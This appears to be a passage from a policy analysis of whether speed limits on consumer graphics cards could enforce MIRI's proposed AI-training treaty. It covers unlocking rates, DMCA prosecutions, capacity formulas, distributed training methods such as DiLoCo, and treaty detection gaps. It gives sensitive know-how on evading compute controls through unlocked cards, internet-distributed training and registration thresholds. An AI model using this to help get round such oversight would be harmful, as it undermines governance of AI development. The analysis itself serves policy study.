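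A similar ban would have little effect on someone who bought a graphics card only to train AI, because training doesn't need the card maker's online services. It might deter a gamer who occasionally trained models, if online games did not run on an unlocked card.

US law also discourages unlocking. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking locks on copyrighted works and trafficking in tools for doing so. The government can grant temporary exemptions for particular uses. Freeman's comment supported an exemption to let phone owners run lawfully obtained apps, and regulators declared jailbreaking legal in the summer of 2010. These exemptions protect owners who unlock their own devices, but not people who sell the tools.

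Prosecutors have mostly charged sellers. Team Xecuter sold devices and an operating system that let people play pirated games on the Nintendo Switch. The FBI arrested Gary Bowser, a Canadian member of the group, in 2020, and Nintendo sued him in 2021, mainly for trafficking in circumvention devices (Dorsey & Whitney, *Nintendo Commences Legal Battle Against Real World Bowser*, 2021). Bowser agreed to pay Nintendo $10 million to settle the lawsuit and $4.5 million in restitution, and was sentenced to 40 months in prison (Engadget, *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes*).

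The US Attorney estimated that the group had cost game companies over $65 million, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Gary Bowser sentenced to over three years in prison over Switch hacks*. Prosecutors asked for five years, partly to deter others, while Bowser's lawyers asked for 19 months and said others had made the big money (TorrentFreak, 2022). Prosecutors also charged a French and a Chinese member of the group, but neither was in custody when Bowser was sentenced, according to TechSpot's *Nintendo says thank you after hacker Gary Bowser is given 40-month sentence*.

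It is hard to tell how many people the case deterred. The case could stop one group from selling a convenient product, but it could not repair the flaw in the Switch's boot ROM or remove tools that people already had. A free tool for unlocking graphics cards, written by someone in a country that would not extradite them, would be even harder to suppress.

The copyright law may not apply to a training limit, because it protects locks that control access to copyrighted works, and a limit on a card's arithmetic does not obviously do that. A government would probably need a separate law against bypassing the limit.

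### A pool of mostly locked devices

Suppose a share *u* of all devices is unlocked and the rest run at a fraction *t* of full speed. If the devices are otherwise equally fast, together they keep *u* + (1 − *u*)*t* of their original capacity. The table applies this formula to a limit that halves training speed and to one that cuts it to 1%.

| Share unlocked | Capacity left if locked devices run at half speed | Capacity left if locked devices run at 1% |
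|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, roughly the recent figure for work phones | 50.05% | 1.1% |
| 5%, the highest estimate for banned Xbox users | 52.5% | 6% |
| 10%, the estimate for iPhones in about 2011 | 55% | 10.9% |
| 30%, iPhones in China at the start of 2013 | 65% | 30.7% |

How many people unlock their devices makes little difference under the half-speed limit, because even a perfect lock leaves half the capacity. It matters a lot under the 1% limit, because if 5% of devices are unlocked, they provide about 84% of the remaining capacity.

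Older devices without a limit count as unlocked. If half the devices in use predate the limit, *u* is at least 50%, and even the stricter limit leaves just over half the capacity available. A strict limit would therefore take years to have much effect, even if its lock worked perfectly.

The formula suits a volunteer project, in which many people lend time on their home computers to a shared training run, but *u* could be much higher for the project than for the population. People keen enough to join are probably more likely than typical owners to unlock their cards. The project could also build a bypass into its own software, as NiceHash did with its mining program, and most volunteers might then unlock their cards without having to learn how.

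### A buyer who unlocks every card

If a company or criminal group buys 1,000 cards and unlocks them all, *u* is 1 and the formula gives 100% of the original capacity for any value of *t*. This is true even if 99.9% of other owners leave their cards locked.

The buyer could also leave the limit in place and buy more cards. At half speed, 2,000 locked cards do the work of 1,000 unlocked ones. At 1% speed, the buyer would need 100,000. If a locked card runs at a fraction *t* of its full speed, unlocking it saves buying 1/*t* − 1 others. If a card costs $1,000, unlocking it is worth up to $1,000 under the half-speed limit and up to $99,000 under the 1% limit, before counting electricity. A stricter limit prevents more training by ordinary owners, but it also gives a serious buyer far more reason to pay for a bypass.

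A low share of jailbroken phones is weak evidence that a training limit would work. Most phone owners have no use for a jailbreak, but that doesn't hinder a spyware company that has paid for one. Cryptocurrency miners, who bought graphics cards in bulk for one purpose, are a closer comparison to AI developers.

### How long training would take

A card that can perform 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second might achieve 40% of that during training, or 8 × 10¹³, because it spends some time moving data and waiting. At that rate, training with 10²² FLOP, the amount at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft treaty, would take one card 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty's ban begins, would take 100 times as long.

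| Training run | Full speed | Half speed | 1% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP on one card | 4 years | 8 years | 400 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP on one card | 400 years | 800 years | 40,000 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 cards, if communication cost nothing | 145 days | 290 days | 40 years |

The assumed speed is realistic for an expensive gaming card, since it lies between the RTX 4090's 165 trillion operations a second and the roughly 210 trillion that Nvidia gives for the newer RTX 5090. MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An H100 counts as 990 trillion operations a second under the treaty, so a consumer machine would run at about 100 to 330 trillion. Many laptops are slower. But the firmware exploit of October 2026 doubled the RTX 4090's peak tensor speed, so an unlocked card could be faster than the table assumes.

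These times suggest that one home user could not train a large model from scratch, with or without a limit. For a buyer with 1,000 cards, a limit that halved the speed would stretch a five-month project to nearly ten months. The buyer could still finish in the original time by using 2,000 cards.

#### Half speed against better methods

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that training efficiency triples each year. If a limit cuts training speed to a fraction *t* of its original value and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the improvement offsets the limit in ln(1/*t*)/ln *g* years. With *g* = 3, that takes about seven and a half months if speed is halved and just over four years if it is cut to 1%.

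Better methods improve the model that somebody can get for 10²² FLOP, but they don't help a card perform more operations, so the times in the table stay the same. Barnett (2025) warns that this kind of progress may weaken controls on computing in general. Chips are improving too, though more slowly. Rahman estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year. Together, the two trends would make up for a halving in about six months for a buyer who could unlock new cards as easily as old ones.

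An agreement that restricted AI research could slow this down. MIRI's treaty would control research into more efficient training methods, including ways of training across many sites. Rahman assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under such an agreement. Those gains would take about 1.7 years to make up for a halving and more than 11 years to make up for a cut to 1%. A limit on hardware is therefore more useful alongside limits on research, though these have their own enforcement difficulties.

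Progress also makes very long training runs pointless. Someone who starts a four-year run today may finish after a rival who waits two years and uses better methods and chips. Rahman calculates, allowing for growing budgets as well, that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months at current rates and about two years under the restrictions. In two years, about 200 unlocked cards could perform 10²⁴ operations if communication took no time. The same work would take about 400 cards with the half-speed limit and 20,000 with the 1% limit.

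### Training across the internet

Communication between the cards slows training, and how much depends on where the cards are. A buyer can put them in one building and connect them with fast cables, but volunteers have to use home internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

Chips have usually had to exchange data after every training step, but a family of methods called DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic:

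1. Each site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains its copy for many steps without contacting the others.
3. The sites send one another a compressed summary of how their copies have changed.
4. They average the changes, update their copies and start again.

A model with 2 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The average American home can upload 57 megabits a second, so sending it would take over nine minutes. Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet in 2026, used about 146-fold compression with very little loss of quality. With that much compression, the upload would take about four seconds.

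Less traffic means less frequent and less exact coordination, which wastes some of the computing. Rahman estimates the useful share by multiplying several factors. Synchronising less often loses about 2% to 10%, and compression about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have diverged after learning from different data. Averaging can keep anywhere from 15% to 90% of the useful work, and tends to keep less with more copies and smaller models. If the three factors were 0.95, 0.99 and 0.5, for example, 47% of the computing would be useful, and the 145-day run would take about 310 days.

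Rahman estimates that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much when spread across many sites with connections of 100 megabits a second as it does in one place. If the same multiple applied to the 1,000 cards, they would need about 14 months to match the 145-day run. But Rahman modelled groups of data-centre chips with a lot of memory, and scattered gaming cards would probably do worse.

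#### Why memory matters

A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold only about 2 billion parameters during training, at 16 bytes per parameter. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP suits a model of about 90 billion parameters. Training that model would fill the memory of 45 such cards.

Volunteers with one card each would have two poor options. They could all train copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, but 10²⁴ FLOP is about 2,000 times the usual amount of training for a model of that size, so most of the work would add little. Or they could divide a larger model among their homes, with each card handling one stage and passing its results to the next. The cards would have to communicate much more often and also compress those results. On Rahman's conservative assumptions, splitting a model into eight stages leaves about 56% of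 the useful computing. Splitting it into 45 stages would presumably leave much less.

A buyer with 45 cards in one room could fit the larger model on them without sending those results over the internet, so the buyer has an advantage over volunteers even before anyone unlocks a card.

#### How far the methods have got

Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters. It used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under half the amount that MIRI's treaty would ban. Its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, so they rarely waited for the network.

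Newer methods also address the problem that owners switch their home computers off. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which the sites do not have to keep in step. According to Rahman, it tolerates some hardware failures and can mix different chips in one run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which is aimed partly at consumer-grade connections, does not require every site to agree exactly after each round. In its experiments, chips spent much more of their time computing, and the run tolerated failed communication better. Training quality was comparable to that of ordinary DiLoCo.

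None of this shows that thousands of home computers could train a large model together. The main factors in Rahman's estimates come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, using at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman extrapolates from these to models at least ten times as large and up to 250 times as many copies.

### Why MIRI changed its treaty

MIRI's treaty originally relied on slow connections to keep small groups of chips from combining. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* conceded that this left a gap. The treaty already banned training across unregistered sites, but inspectors who found one small site might be unable to prove it belonged to a larger network.

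MIRI responded by also requiring registration for any group of chips with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI said this would force anyone evading the treaty to use five times as many sites and would nearly double their costs. Rahman's full paper, published the following month, gives a smaller cost increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The change would restrict gaming cards less, because MIRI describes the threshold in terms of high-bandwidth memory, which data-centre chips use, and gaming cards use a cheaper type. A large collection of gaming cards would still exceed the threshold for computing capacity, but the treaty's inspectors would have to know it existed.

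Rahman doubts that governments could detect the training from internet traffic, because the data is encrypted and an ordinary home connection can carry it. Keeping track of chips and rewarding whistleblowers look more promising, since every extra site needs people to set it up and maintain it. Volunteers would maintain their own computers, but a project that had to recruit thousands of strangers could hardly stay secret.

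### Comparing this with Plan A's estimate

Plan A estimates that a frontier training run would need 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which already allows for the losses from linking them. Combining this estimate with the capacity formula shows how a limit would affect such a project.

If every device were limited to half speed and hardly any were unlocked, the project would need 10% to 20% of the world's devices. If the limit were 1% of full speed and 0.1% of devices were unlocked, all the world's devices together would have only 1.1% of their original capacity, which is not enough. If 5% were unlocked, they would have about 6%. The project would then need at least 84% of all devices on Plan A's lower estimate, and even all of them would be too few on the higher one. A strict limit could therefore prevent this kind of training even after a public bypass, as long as most owners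 did not use the bypass and most older devices were no longer in use.

But this project was already implausible. It would be very hard to hide, and the largest decentralised run so far, which used AI chips, reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten. If that run was Covenant-72B, the 0.1% figure implies that a frontier run would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Plan A's percentage averages in hundreds of millions of slow phones, so it is a poor guide to what a buyer could do with only the fastest gaming cards. At 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 40% utilization, 500,000 such cards could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 145 days if communication between them took no time. A real run would need more cards, because each has little memory for a model of that size. At 400 watts each, even 500,000 would draw 200 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. Limiting the cards to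 half speed would raise the 500,000 to a million, and limiting them to 1% of full speed would raise it to 50 million, but the number would fall back to 500,000 if the buyer could unlock them all.
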